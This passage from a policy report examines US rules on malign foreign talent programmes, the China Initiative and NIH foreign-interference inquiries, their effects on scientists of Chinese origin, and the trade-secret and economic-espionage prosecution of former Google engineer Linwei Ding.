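The Act forbids agencies to target or stigmatise people by race, ethnicity or national origin. None of the five agencies had assessed whether its safeguards achieved this, and only NIH had data that allowed a test. GAO found that Asian researchers faced a larger share of allegations at NIH, but found no statistically significant difference by race in how often cases ended in serious violations. The Energy Department rejected the recommendation to assess its safeguards, arguing that it had designed its process to prevent discrimination.

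Auditors have also found problems with detection. Agencies use different tools to vet foreign ties, and government databases lack the common identifiers needed to match suspect foreign organisations with grant recipients, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Recommends Strengthening Interagency Collaboration to Prevent Foreign Interference in R&D Funding*. These audits examined procedures and fairness but did not measure whether less know-how left the country.

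### Tighter practice in 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon's rules go furthest beyond the common ones. Its 2026 decision matrix, a table that reviewers use to judge proposals for fundamental research, bars funding if a covered individual is actively taking part in a malign programme. The matrix also requires measures to reduce the risk if the person took part within the past five years, or if a co-author did (Department of War, 2026). Co-authorship alone cannot justify a rejection, but it can lead to extra conditions for a professor who has never joined a malign programme. Reviewers may look for signs of such links in CVs, university websites, published acknowledgements and social media posts.

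The Department of War issued its updated risk matrix for fundamental research on 9 March 2026, and it took effect within 60 days, according to Northwestern University's *Department of War Issues Updated Risk Matrix for Fundamental Research* (2026). The matrix implemented a January memorandum that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, announced in the department's *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*.

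In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, Congress continued the previous year's limit on Pentagon money for research with institutions on the section 1286 list, according to AAU's *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement*. Officials can waive the limit for a particular grant in the interest of national security. In August the Pentagon ordered 30 universities to audit their foreign partnerships, mostly with Chinese universities (Hollingsworth 2026, *Pentagon pushes ‘zero tolerance’ audit on foreign university partnerships*). To stay eligible for federal research money, the universities had to report by 31 August and end problematic partnerships, according to the Department of War.

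The White House published its own plans that month in OSTP's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026). The strategy calls for automated vetting of proposals, continuous monitoring of some funded projects, universal reporting forms, and a ban on fundamental research funding for companies on a list of Chinese military companies. None of its research security measures changes the definition in section 10638 or extends the talent ban to people who receive no federal money.

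Larger changes to grant-making were still proposals in July 2026. They included a rewrite of the National Science Foundation's rulebook, according to the Atlantic Council's *How will Trump’s new science strategy change US research?*.

### A professor with a part-time Qiming contract

Suppose a computer science professor with a National Science Foundation grant signs a Qiming contract to work 60 days a year at a Chinese university. Qiming contracts are not public, so the terms here are those of the 2016 part-time contract among the foundation's published examples.

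The professor's salary and loaned home count as compensation. The sponsorship test is easy to meet because the host university is in China.

One harmful term is then enough, and the strongest candidate is the ban on telling third parties, including the foundation and the American university, what the contract contains. The foundation is entitled to ask for the terms of the job, which weakens any argument by the professor that the ban hides only the terms and not the job itself. The patent clause is another ground, because it could transfer inventions that the American university owns or that the grant paid for. The post may also break the grant's terms on conflicts of commitment.

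Other clauses are less clearly harmful. Training students and inviting lecturers differs from recruiting them into the programme. A requirement to get the host's consent before leaving early is restrictive, but it does not obviously limit departure to extraordinary circumstances.

The professor must disclose the contract and cannot truthfully sign the certificate, and the foundation may not fund the proposal. If the professor signs the Chinese contract after winning the grant, they cannot truthfully sign the next annual certificate. The university must, as far as practicable, keep the professor off other federally funded projects. A false certificate could lead to loss of the grant, ineligibility for future awards and a criminal referral.

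If the American university approved the post, the contract allowed full disclosure, each university kept the inventions made in its own laboratory, and none of the other harmful terms applied, the professor would only have to disclose the job. The foundation could still intervene if the work overlapped with the grant. A professor who gave up a malign contract before applying could also receive funding, though the Pentagon would attach conditions for five years.

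Universities can set broader rules. Harvard University's *Policy on Participation in Foreign Talent Recruitment Programs* (2024) applies the ban and the annual certification to all sponsored research, whether or not the money is federal.

### The same offer to an engineer at a private laboratory

If an engineer who trains models at a private AI company, with no federal research money, signed the same contract, it would still meet the definition of a malign programme, because the engineer would receive pay from a Chinese institution and promise to keep the contract secret from third parties, including the employer. The patent clause could also transfer the company's inventions.

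However, the definition has no effect on its own. The engineer is not a covered individual, because there is no federally funded project and no agency to designate them as one.

| | Professor with a federal grant | Engineer without federal money |
|---|---|---|
| Contract meets the definition | Yes | Yes |
| Must disclose it to a funding agency | Yes | No |
| Must certify every year | Yes | No |
| Must take research security training | Yes | No |
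| Agency can demand a copy | Yes, through the university | No |
| Penalty under the talent rules | Loss of funding or removal from the project | None |
| Trade-secret and export law | Applies | Applies |

The engineer may still be breaching their employment contract, since employers can forbid outside work. Trade-secret and export law also apply, but whether the engineer breaks them depends on what information they take or share, not on joining the programme.

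The engineer's position would change if the company took federal research money. The certification duty covers any organisation that applies for an award, and the Pentagon's definition covers any outside entity that does research with Pentagon money. Even then, the duty would reach only people important to the funded project, and colleagues who trained the company's main model with private money would remain outside it. Start-ups can come under the rules through federal research awards for small businesses, though the trade journalist Elodie Collins (2026) reported in *GAO Discovers Inconsistent Implementation of Practices for Managing Foreign Adversary Risks* that checks on these awards are uneven. An engineer who became a contract employee of a federal research agency would face the stricter ban, which covers every foreign talent programme.

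### Extending the rule to private laboratories

Extending the ban would cover the companies that build most frontier models. It would be most useful against secret part-time posts, which allow repeated transfers. An annual certificate would warn engineers who had not understood what they were signing. It would also give employers grounds to act on a false answer without first proving that files had been taken. Taiwan and South Korea already have recruitment rules that cover private firms.

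To extend the rule to companies without federal grants, Congress would have to do more than delete the words about federal funding. Agencies can enforce the present rule by refusing or withdrawing grants, so Congress would need a different penalty for these companies, such as a fine, a criminal offence or the loss of government contracts. It would also have to rewrite the four harmful terms that depend on a research award, and decide which employees to cover and who would inspect their contracts.

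Checking company staff would be harder than checking university researchers, because Pentagon reviewers rely on CVs, websites and publications, which reveal much less about people who work at companies. Enforcement would depend heavily on honest answers from people who had promised a foreign employer to keep quiet about the arrangement.

Excluding a dishonest engineer might also backfire. The Federation of American Scientists argues that a researcher who loses federal funding on security grounds still has the idea and has more reason to look for money elsewhere, possibly from a hostile government. The argument is about rare, unscrupulous researchers, so the effect may be small. The same reasoning would apply if a company dismissed an engineer over a Chinese side job, because the engineer could then take that job full-time.

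Above all, a ban on current participation would not stop anyone from resigning. An annual certificate would not have restricted Wu Yonghui's move to ByteDance or Yao Shunyu's to Tencent. Someone who had applied to a programme but not yet joined could also truthfully sign one.

AI companies could get much of the benefit without waiting for Congress by requiring their staff to declare foreign posts every year, as Harvard does for research without federal money. A statute would add a common standard and public penalties, but it would still not cover full-time moves.

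## The China Initiative and the NIH investigations

The Justice Department began the China Initiative in November 2018 to prosecute Chinese espionage and undisclosed posts at Chinese institutions. It ended the campaign about six months before the ban on malign talent programmes became law in August 2022. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research, ran a parallel effort that used its grants as leverage. It told universities which of their scientists it suspected and expected the universities to act. Far more scientists have lost their jobs because of the NIH inquiries than because of the prosecutions.

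### A programme without a definition

Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the initiative to stop industrial espionage, as one of his last acts in office. The Department of Justice's goals also included using the foreign agents law against people who secretly promoted China's political agenda, and giving federal prosecutors material to raise awareness in their districts. Civil rights groups complained that John Demers, who ran the department's National Security Division, had told all 94 districts to bring cases of Chinese espionage or theft, with no apparent reason to think such crimes were happening in each of them.

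The Justice Department never defined a China Initiative case. Its web page once listed a turtle-smuggling ring, which a former official thought was included by mistake. Reporters from MIT Technology Review compiled their own list and questioned the department in November 2021. Two days later, the department revised its page. The reporters found that it had removed 17 cases and 39 defendants and added two cases and five defendants. Totals for the initiative therefore depend on which list is used.

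### Why prosecutors charged non-disclosure

Joining a Chinese talent programme was legal, and trade-secret law seldom protects academic research because most academics intend to publish it. Prosecutors therefore often had no theft to charge, even if a professor was helping a Chinese laboratory. Adam Hickey, a deputy assistant attorney general at the Department of Justice, acknowledged that membership was "not per se illegal" and that the research "may not always be protected as a trade secret".

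Prosecutors could also bring cases over grant forms. Applicants for federal money must list their other jobs and funding, and knowingly giving a false answer can be a crime even if the applicant passes on no secrets. Prosecutors could add a charge of wire fraud, which means using electronic communications in a scheme to get money by deceit. Evidence for these cases was easier to find, since investigators could compare a form with a Chinese university's website or the acknowledgements in a paper. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors must show that the defendant stole a trade secret intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Andrew Lelling, a former US attorney in Boston, said there were so many disclosure cases because espionage cases took longer to investigate.

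Prosecutors still had to prove that the scientist meant to deceive and that the omission was material, meaning it could have affected the agency's decision. Both were hard to show while the forms were vague. Wuyuan Lu, a virologist at the University of Maryland who came under an NIH inquiry, said he would not have known "where, how, and what to disclose".

### The record in numbers

Three counts from the end of the initiative differ in what they cover.

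| Count | What it covers | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| MIT Technology Review | 77 known cases | 23 about research integrity, mostly non-disclosure; 12 about trade-secret theft or economic espionage |
| Bloomberg News | 50 indictments on the department's web page | 38% charged academics with fraud for non-disclosure; about 20% concerned sanctions or exports; about 20% concerned economic espionage |
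| Xie and colleagues | Academic scientists only | About 150 openly investigated, about 24 charged |

The last row comes from *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022), a study of the initiative's effects on scientists of Chinese origin.

Allegations that secrets had reached China were rare. Bloomberg found three indictments that alleged a transfer to Chinese agents. Seven of the 12 theft and espionage cases on its list involved only theft charges. It also found 19 cases in which investigators suspected the accused of taking part in Thousand Talents. Fourteen of those concerned non-disclosure, and prosecutors did not accuse any of the 14 of passing American intellectual property to China.

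Convictions were also few, at least among academics. The department conceded in November 2020 that it had convicted academics in only three cases, according to *Two years of the DOJ's China Initiative*, an article from the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology. Another tally found eight convictions or guilty pleas in 28 prosecutions. Four of the eight people were professors of Chinese descent, none of whom was convicted of espionage or theft. Prosecutors had dropped nearly half of the academic fraud cases that Bloomberg counted, and about 90 per cent of everyone on its list was of Chinese descent.

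Axios' *DOJ’s China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* describes some of the initiative's verdicts as clear cases of economic espionage and others as punishment for fairly minor administrative lapses. Emily Weinstein, then an analyst at CSET, argued that the Justice Department should handle the two kinds of case separately, because combining them did "more harm than good".

### Four prosecutions

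| Scientist | Charges | Alleged tie to China | Outcome | Transfer of secrets proved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles Lieber, Harvard | False statements; false tax returns | Talent programme; paid post in Wuhan | Convicted | No |
| Gang Chen, MIT | Hiding ties while taking Energy Department grants | Contracts, appointments and awards | Charges dropped, January 2022 | No |
| Anming Hu, University of Tennessee | Fraud and false statements | University ties hidden from NASA | Acquitted, September 2021 | No |
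| Feng Tao, University of Kansas | Wire fraud; false statement | Contract to teach in China | Last conviction overturned, July 2024 | No |

Lieber, who chaired Harvard's chemistry department, was the initiative's best-known success. Wuhan University of Technology had recruited and paid him to set up a research laboratory, Ambrose recounts for the American Physical Society. Lieber told federal investigators that he had not taken part in a talent programme, and he left the income off his tax returns. Officials worried about hidden contracts like this one, and the court convicted him of lying about it. Prosecutors did not charge him with giving Wuhan anything secret.

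The government had much less evidence against Chen, a mechanical engineer. Part of the dispute concerned $25 million from the Southern University of Science and Technology in China. MIT's president said the university's contract was with MIT itself. About 170 colleagues signed a letter disputing the charges, and MIT paid for his defence. A year after his arrest, prosecutors asked the court to dismiss the case. By then his laboratory had closed and his research group had broken up. Chen has since moved to topics with less obvious commercial uses and avoids working with researchers from China.

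Hu's case reached trial first. FBI agents had watched him for 21 months without finding evidence of espionage. It emerged at trial that the lead agent had given university administrators a presentation suggesting that Hu had links to the Chinese military, which the agent did not believe. The jury deadlocked in June 2021. When the government sought a retrial, Judge Thomas Varlan acquitted Hu and wrote that no rational jury could find a scheme to defraud NASA. The university, which had fired Hu, reinstated him in 2022.

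The investigation of Tao began with a false tip. A former colleague who felt she had received too little credit on a paper demanded $310,000 from him, then used fake email accounts to report him to the FBI as a "tech spy". The FBI used her allegations to obtain a search warrant, and agents searching his emails found a contract to teach in China. His lawyers said he had only discussed the job and never signed. A judge threw out three fraud convictions in 2022, and an appeal court overturned the remaining one, for a false statement, in 2024. He told the South China Morning Post that he had lost almost everything.

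These four cases drew the most attention, and some less publicized prosecutions were more successful. Courts convicted Xiao-Jiang Li of Emory University, a Thousand Talents participant, and sent Song-Guo Zheng of Ohio State University to prison for lying on grant applications. But both convictions were for deceit about jobs and money, and the courts did not have to decide whether any know-how had been transferred.

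### The end of the initiative

Matthew Olsen, who took over the National Security Division in late 2021, reviewed the programme and ended it on 23 February 2022. In *Countering Nation-State Threats*, the speech announcing the decision, Olsen (2022) maintained that genuine security concerns had driven the department's work. But he said that grouping cases under a China label had helped create the perception that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. He also acknowledged complaints that the grant cases were creating a "chilling atmosphere" for scientists.

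Olsen changed how academic cases were handled as well as the name. His division would supervise them and weigh the evidence of intent and materiality, and any connection to national or economic security, before choosing between criminal charges and civil or administrative remedies. Scientists who voluntarily corrected old forms and settled the matter with their funding agency would be less likely to face prosecution. Pending cases continued, and Olsen told reporters he was "comfortable" with them (Michigan Public, 2022). Trade-secret and espionage law did not change, and prosecutors later used it against the Google engineer Linwei Ding.

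### How the NIH inquiries worked

NIH began looking into foreign interference in 2016 and started contacting universities about individual scientists in July 2018. *Foreign Interference in National Institutes of Health Funding and Grant Making Processes* (Lauer, 2021), a summary by the official who ran NIH's external grants, describes the method. Tips came from the FBI, from universities reporting their own staff, and from NIH employees who noticed that a scientist's papers acknowledged foreign grants missing from the scientist's NIH documents. NIH then asked the university to explain, and the university searched its files and reported back. Lauer calls these "compliance reviews" and stresses that they are not government investigations.

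Universities had a strong reason to satisfy NIH because it controlled so much of their funding. Brian Strahl, who chaired a department at the University of North Carolina, said he had heard repeatedly that almost $1 billion in grants was at risk unless the university immediately removed the biochemist Yue Xiong. Xiong denied the allegations. In May 2020 the university gave him two days to resign or be fired.

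*Brief Summary of NIH Foreign Interference Cases* (Valdez, Runko and colleagues, 2026) covers results to June 2026. Since 2017 NIH has received allegations about 721 scientists and has contacted universities about 273 of them, about three-quarters of whom identified as Asian. NIH found at least one serious violation in 236 cases, including 140 undisclosed talent awards, and no violation in 10. Universities removed 179 scientists from NIH grants. The government secured repayments of $39.6 million in 55 cases, only six of which needed Justice Department action.

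"Serious violation" here means hidden money, awards or financial interests, not leaked know-how, although some of the conduct came close to that. In one of Lauer's anonymised accounts, which are based on real cases, a scientist at an American medical school held a secret six-month contract abroad that came with a laboratory, staff and more than $500,000 a year. After NIH funded one of his proposals, he had it translated and won a second grant for the same work from a foreign agency. The school repaid NIH more than $1 million. The foreign laboratory got a research plan that NIH had already paid for, but the ideas were the scientist's own.

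Sharing other people's unpublished ideas is a clearer leak. One scientist whom Lauer describes passed confidential grant applications to colleagues in China after signing a promise not to share them. But violations of the peer review rules accounted for only 9 of the first 189 cases, according to ASBMB's *NIH continues to investigate scientists’ foreign ties*.

Some inquiries went badly wrong. In November 2018, the University of Connecticut told NIH that a Chinese grant NIH was asking about belonged to a different Li Wang. NIH did not accept this, and the university eventually decided to fire its own Li Wang, who resigned. In 2021 an arbitrator awarded her $1.4 million because the university had suspended and dismissed her without just cause.

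Jane Ying Wu, a neuroscientist at Northwestern University, joined Thousand Talents in 2009 to help run a laboratory in Beijing. NIH closed its inquiry into her in December 2023, and prosecutors never charged her. Her medical school shut her laboratory in May 2024, and she took her own life that July. A lawsuit alleges that Northwestern had already broken up her team and given her grants to colleagues. *Pandora's Box* quotes a 2024 statement by Monica Bertagnolli, NIH's director, acknowledging that government action had created "a difficult climate" for Asian researchers, which she described as an unintended consequence.

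### How many scientists lost their jobs

Published figures for lost jobs range from about 50 to about 250. The figures up to 122 come from successive counts, which rose as NIH's inquiries continued.

| Date of count | Scientists NIH had asked about | Dismissed, resigned or retired early |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 189 | 54 |
| June 2021 | 214 | 79 |
| 2024 | 255 | 112 |
| June 2026 | 273 | 122 |

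NextShark's *NIH acknowledges ‘difficult climate’ for Asian scientists created by China Initiative* reports that 112 scientists lost their jobs. Other accounts put the number at about 250, which is close to the 255 scientists about whom NIH had contacted universities by then. The 112 were 44 per cent of that group. The higher figure therefore probably counts everyone under inquiry, including those who kept their jobs.

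These numbers all cover NIH cases, although accounts often attribute them to the China Initiative. They leave out people such as Hu, whose trouble began with a prosecution over NASA money. They also leave out 57 scientists who kept their jobs but whose universities barred them from NIH grants, which can end a career in a field that depends on such grants.

### Did scientists leave or stop working with China?

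Xie and colleagues used the addresses on 2.3 million papers to find scientists of Chinese origin who had moved from the United States to China. By 2018 junior scientists were returning at four to five times the average annual rate for 2005 to 2010, and experienced ones at three to four times. By 2021 the figure was five to six times in most fields.

Returns to China were already rising steeply before the initiative began, as Chinese universities grew richer, and the study has no comparison group to show how much they would have risen without it. The pandemic also overlapped with the later years. The evidence from the life sciences, the field of NIH's inquiries, is mixed. Returns of experienced life scientists increased after 2019, as one would expect if the inquiries drove them out, but returns of junior ones slowed.

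The same team surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. The team conducted the survey for the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group that formed in response to Chen's arrest, and the respondents were not a random sample. Xie and colleagues warn that both main sources of bias would exaggerate the initiative's harm. Researchers who think about leaving may not leave, and Xie and colleagues note that only a very small share of these scientists had returned to China.

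Among respondents who had held federal grants, 45 per cent now wanted to avoid applying for them, and most of those gave fear of legal liability for mistakes on forms as a reason. Engineers and computer scientists were especially likely to say so. Scientists who give up federal money also leave the system that requires disclosure, so the prosecutions may have made some foreign ties harder for the government to see.

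*The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared American scientists who had previously worked with partners in China with scientists whose foreign partners were elsewhere. The working paper followed more than 113,000 scientists from 2015 to 2021. In an early version of the study, the number of papers hardly changed, but citations to the China group's work fell by 7 per cent relative to the others, according to Times Higher Education (*China crackdown 'hit US scientists' research quality'*). A later version put the fall at 10 per cent, according to Setopati, a Nepali news site.

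The fall was larger in fields with more NIH money and more collaboration with China, which supports the view that the inquiries caused it. But those fields also had the most to lose when the pandemic cut off Chinese partners, so the comparison cannot fully separate the two causes. Scientists interviewed for the study said they were reluctant to start or continue work with Chinese colleagues. Officials who worry about leaks might count that reluctance as a success, but the study measured published work, which anyone in China could already read.

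*Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (Wang, 2024) profiled 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent at 108 American universities in the summer of 2024. About half had started their first American faculty job since 2018. Wang concludes that political tension had made it harder to keep mid-career and senior professors.

That conclusion does not follow from the data. Wang looked at one moment in time and did not count anyone who had left. By Wang's figures, the group had grown by around 10 per cent a year since 2000. At that rate it would double in a little over seven years, so about half of its members would be recent arrivals even if nobody had resigned. Nearly half of the newest appointments were in AI, so universities were still hiring AI researchers of Chinese descent in the years when fear was supposedly greatest.

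### Song-Chun Zhu's move to Beijing

Song-Chun Zhu is the AI researcher whose departure from the United States people most often link to the initiative. He directed a centre for computer vision and machine cognition at the University of California, Los Angeles. Xie and colleagues report that after he announced in 2019 that he planned to return to China, an article thanking Donald Trump and the China Initiative for sending such people home circulated widely on Chinese social media. Zhu moved in 2020 to lead a consortium aiming to build artificial general intelligence, according to CSET's *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question*. He later became dean of Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

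The pseudonymous article is weak evidence of Zhu's motives. His own public comments on AI suggest that he had scientific reasons to go. In *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (Yuan, 2025), a summary of a January 2025 interview translated by CSET, Zhu argued that China should not simply follow the American focus on language models that need vast amounts of data and computing power. He wanted several approaches at once, including models of human cognition and methods that learn from little data. The interview was about national strategy and took place years after he left, so it is only indirect evidence of his reasons. Still, a consortium of his own would have let him pursue those ideas on a large scale, whatever he thought of American politics.

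Zhu brought decades of experience in running a laboratory and training students. But he left before the race to build large language models and favoured a different approach, so he was an unlikely source for the training methods that American companies now keep secret.

### Did the cases deter hidden contracts?

Defenders of the crackdown argue that it made hidden contracts risky and taught universities to ask about them. In *The China Initiative* (2020), the Department of Justice's review of the initiative's second year, Attorney General William Barr claimed "incredible strides" against China's efforts. In the think-tank report *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), Darren Tromblay still regards insiders as the most damaging channel for Chinese espionage and counts Thousand Talents among the programmes responsible.

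NIH's figures give this argument some support. New cases peaked in 2019 and have fallen since. Universities reported the problem themselves in 20 of the 158 cases from 2018 and 2019, and in 65 of the 115 cases since then. This large increase fits the claim that universities now look for undisclosed ties and report them. Clearer forms and Olsen's leniency towards people who corrected old ones may also have helped, so the change cannot be credited to the prosecutions alone.

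The fall in cases is weak evidence that hidden contracts became rarer. The FBI had been NIH's best source on talent programmes, but its referrals dropped from 42 in the first two years to 11 in the following six and a half. An undisclosed talent award turned up in 49 of those 53 cases, compared with 50 of the 135 that NIH staff found themselves. With fewer referrals, NIH would have found fewer contracts even if scientists were signing as many as before. China also stopped publishing the names of its recruits in the same period, which made the contracts harder to detect.

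Even when the pressure ended a hidden arrangement, it did not always keep the scientist's knowledge in the United States. Xiang-Dong Fu, a biologist at the University of California, San Diego, received a monthly income from Thousand Talents between 2012 and 2016 and said his superior knew. NIH barred him from its grants for four years. The university then pursued its own case and let him choose between resigning and a four-year unpaid suspension. He resigned, and in 2023 he joined Westlake University in Hangzhou. Kun-Liang Guan, a biochemist also at UC San Diego, lost access to NIH grants for two years and moved to Westlake too, after more than 30 years in the United States.

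A scientist who leaves for good can no longer carry new American results back and forth, as a part-time recruit can. But Fu and Guan took all of their experience with them and now work in China full-time. Two cases do not establish how often this happened, but they do mean that counting broken contracts or lost jobs is a poor way to measure how much know-how stayed in the United States.

### Attempts to revive the initiative

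Republicans in Congress have tried several times to bring the programme back. The House of Representatives passed two bills in September 2024 that critics described as a revival. A year later its Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 for a spending package with language directing the Justice Department to restore the initiative's policies. Tom Cole, an Oklahoma Republican, defended the language as necessary against Chinese technology theft. Lawmakers removed it in January 2026 after 82 groups backed a letter of protest, according to *House drops effort to revive China Initiative* (Samson, 2026).

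Some lawyers think the China Initiative has resumed without the name. In *‘China Initiative 2.0’*, Seth (2026) reports claims by immigration lawyers and activists that the second Trump administration has stepped up its pursuit of Chinese researchers. Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor, said in June 2026 that investigations had risen sharply but that most had not led to charges. Clay Zhu, a California lawyer, said the authorities now preferred civil enforcement, which attracted less attention and worked better, according to NextShark's *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*.

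The criminal cases that have gone ahead mostly involve younger people and a different offence. UDN's *美重啟中國計畫？*, a Taiwanese report on investigations by American journalists, describes four Chinese postdoctoral researchers who were convicted and then deported. The charges concerned biological materials they had brought or sent into the United States, including a wheat fungus, and in some cases wrong customs labels. Prosecutors called the fungus a potential weapon of agricultural terrorism, but plant scientists replied that the strain was already widespread in America. In May 2026, Roger Innes, an Indiana University biologist who had defended the researchers, found his laboratory sealed. The university first said the Department of Agriculture had requested this, but the department denied it.

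Federal officials say they are protecting American farming and national security. The materials in these cases were entering the country, so the prosecutions did not stop know-how from leaving.

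## The prosecution of Google engineer Linwei Ding

Prosecutors in the China Initiative could seldom show that a professor had taken anything. In the case of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer charged in 2024, prosecutors had records of him copying hundreds of internal files to a personal account while he arranged a career in China. A San Francisco jury convicted him of trade-secret theft and economic espionage in January 2026. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. Less than seven months later, the judge threw out the espionage verdicts, and both sides have appealed.

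### What Ding copied

Ding came to California from China in 2010 for a master's degree and joined Google in 2019, where he worked on cluster engineering. He was also looking for a job in China. According to The Wire China's coverage of the trial, a recruiter put him in touch with six Chinese companies between 2021 and early 2022, with little success. In May 2022 he had a video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up that then worked on data privacy. That month he began uploading Google files.

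Ding copied text and screenshots from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. A member of Google's security team testified that this removed details the company's monitoring software relied on, such as the author and the original folder.

The files described Google's AI supercomputers. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), which sets out the final charges, lists seven categories of trade secrets. They covered the internal workings of the TPU, an AI chip that Google designs for itself, and the machines and software built around it. They also covered Google's systems for running GPUs, the AI chips it buys from another company, and a network card that moves data quickly between machines. The files would have helped someone build a machine for training large models, but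 none of the categories included model weights or a training recipe.

Published counts of the files differ, mostly because they measure different things. The indictment gives more than 1,000 unique files. Prosecutors later put the total at 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, and said 105 of the documents contained trade secrets, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. The Wire China counts 2,425 pages of alleged secrets, which fits the "more than two thousand pages" in the Justice Department's verdict announcement, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Mint gives more than 500 files.

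### From Rongshu to Zhisuan

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | Ding starts uploading Google files |
| June 2022 | Rongshu offers him the post of chief technology officer |
| 17 April 2023 | Last date in the theft and espionage charges; uploads continue until 2 May |
| 30 May 2023 | Ding applies to a Chinese start-up programme on behalf of his own company, Zhisuan |
| October and November 2023 | He incorporates Zhisuan and meets state-owned and local-government partners |
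| December 2023 | He applies to a Shanghai talent programme, downloads the stolen files to his own computer and resigns from Google |
| 6 January 2024 | FBI agents search his home, a day before his one-way flight to Beijing |
| March 2024 | Prosecutors charge four counts of theft, and expand the case to 14 counts in February 2025 |
| 29 January 2026 | The jury convicts him on seven counts of theft and seven of espionage |
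| 20 August 2026 | The judge acquits him of espionage |
| 1 September 2026 | The judge sentences him to 12 months in prison, less a day |
| 19 October 2026 | The State Department sanctions Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies |

Rongshu offered Ding 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800) plus a bonus and shares. Ding was in China from late October 2022 to March 2023 and met potential investors for Rongshu there. He did not tell Google about the job. Several private venture funds turned the project down. One wanted more detail on how the system would work to judge whether the plan was feasible.

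Ding left Rongshu in April 2023 and started Zhisuan. He planned to sell software that would link tens of thousands of chips into a single platform. MiraclePlus, a Beijing start-up incubator run by the former Microsoft executive Lu Qi, accepted the company. In November Ding signed an agreement giving a MiraclePlus affiliate 7 per cent of Zhisuan in return for investment. That month he sent colleagues a document that mentioned their experience with Google's platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

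Google's security staff noticed a separate upload of 66 files in early December and questioned Ding by video. He was in China at the time, but had arranged for an intern to swipe his badge at the office. He denied having another job and signed a statement saying he had deleted everything, and the investigator closed the case. Google discovered the earlier uploads only at the end of the month, after someone outside the company reported that Ding had pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing.

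Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the stolen documents to anyone, or even opened them after uploading them. Their closest evidence of a transfer was a video he made for his MiraclePlus application. An executive there watched it in August 2023, and prosecutors said it showed Ding explaining technology that Google had built. The case therefore shows that Google lost control of its secrets, but not that a Chinese company obtained the documents.

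### Two offences in one law

Prosecutors charged Ding with two offences, both created by the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 and set out in sections 1831 and 1832 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code.

| | Economic espionage (section 1831) | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | Taking, copying, receiving or possessing a trade secret without authorisation | The same |
| Who must stand to benefit | A foreign government, or a body or agent acting for it | Anyone other than the owner |
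| Kind of benefit | Any, including strategic or reputational | Economic |
| Harm to the owner | Prosecutors need not prove it | The thief must intend it or know of it |
| Maximum for each count | 15 years and $5 million | 10 years and $250,000 |
| Result for Ding | Acquitted on seven counts | Convicted on seven counts |

For either offence, prosecutors first had to prove that the documents were trade secrets. They pointed to Google's badge checks, activity logs and confidentiality agreements as evidence that the company had taken reasonable steps to protect the documents. The two sides disagreed more about the documents' value. According to Law360's chronology of the case, *USA v. Ding*, the prosecution argued that the technology was extremely valuable, and an MIT computer science professor testified on its behalf. Steve Novak, an expert for the defence, found it "very implausible" that anyone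 could use the 105 documents to rebuild Google's system or parts of it.

The jury took less than three hours to convict Ding on every count. In June 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions. He cited "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026).

### Why the espionage verdicts failed

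Before the trial, Ding tried to get the espionage charges dismissed, arguing that no government had sponsored the theft and that he had not disclosed any secrets. Chhabria ruled in June 2025 that the law requires neither, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets*. It is enough that the defendant intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government. Chhabria let the charges go to trial because an internal Zhisuan memo described plans to sell services to public universities and city governments. But he already doubted that Ding wanted to benefit the Chinese state rather than profit from an opportunity it offered.

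Prosecutors had plenty of evidence at trial that Ding sought business with the Chinese state. In November 2023 he told Lu Qi that Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, would invest 10 million yuan if Lu took part. The next day he met officials from a government-sponsored industrial zone in Chongqing. His pitch to investors listed a state-owned supercomputer maker as a prospective customer. In his application to the Shanghai talent programme, he promised to help China build world-class computing infrastructure.

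The prosecution's case to the jury was that Ding stole the secrets between May 2022 and April 2023, but the evidence of his dealings with the state began in September 2023 at the earliest. A defendant must have the required intent when committing the crime. Ding's application to a talent programme in December could show what he wanted then, but could not by itself prove that he had wanted the same thing when he copied the files. At a hearing in June 2026, Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to infer from those dealings what Ding had intended in the spring, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

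Prosecutor Casey Boome replied that a reasonable jury could infer from Ding's later actions that he had a plan as early as May 2022. People often plan before they act, and defendants rarely write down their intentions. Boome said it would be "remarkable" to rule that no rational juror could draw that inference.

The prosecutors' other reply was that Ding committed a theft when he moved the files to his own computer in December, while he was openly courting the state, so there was no gap between the two. Chhabria answered that Ding had already stolen the files, so moving them to another device was not a second theft. He also said prosecutors had never told the jury that the download was a theft. Their account of it had also changed between May, when they described the uploads and downloads as separate instances of the same crime, and June, when they described them as different means of committing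 one crime.

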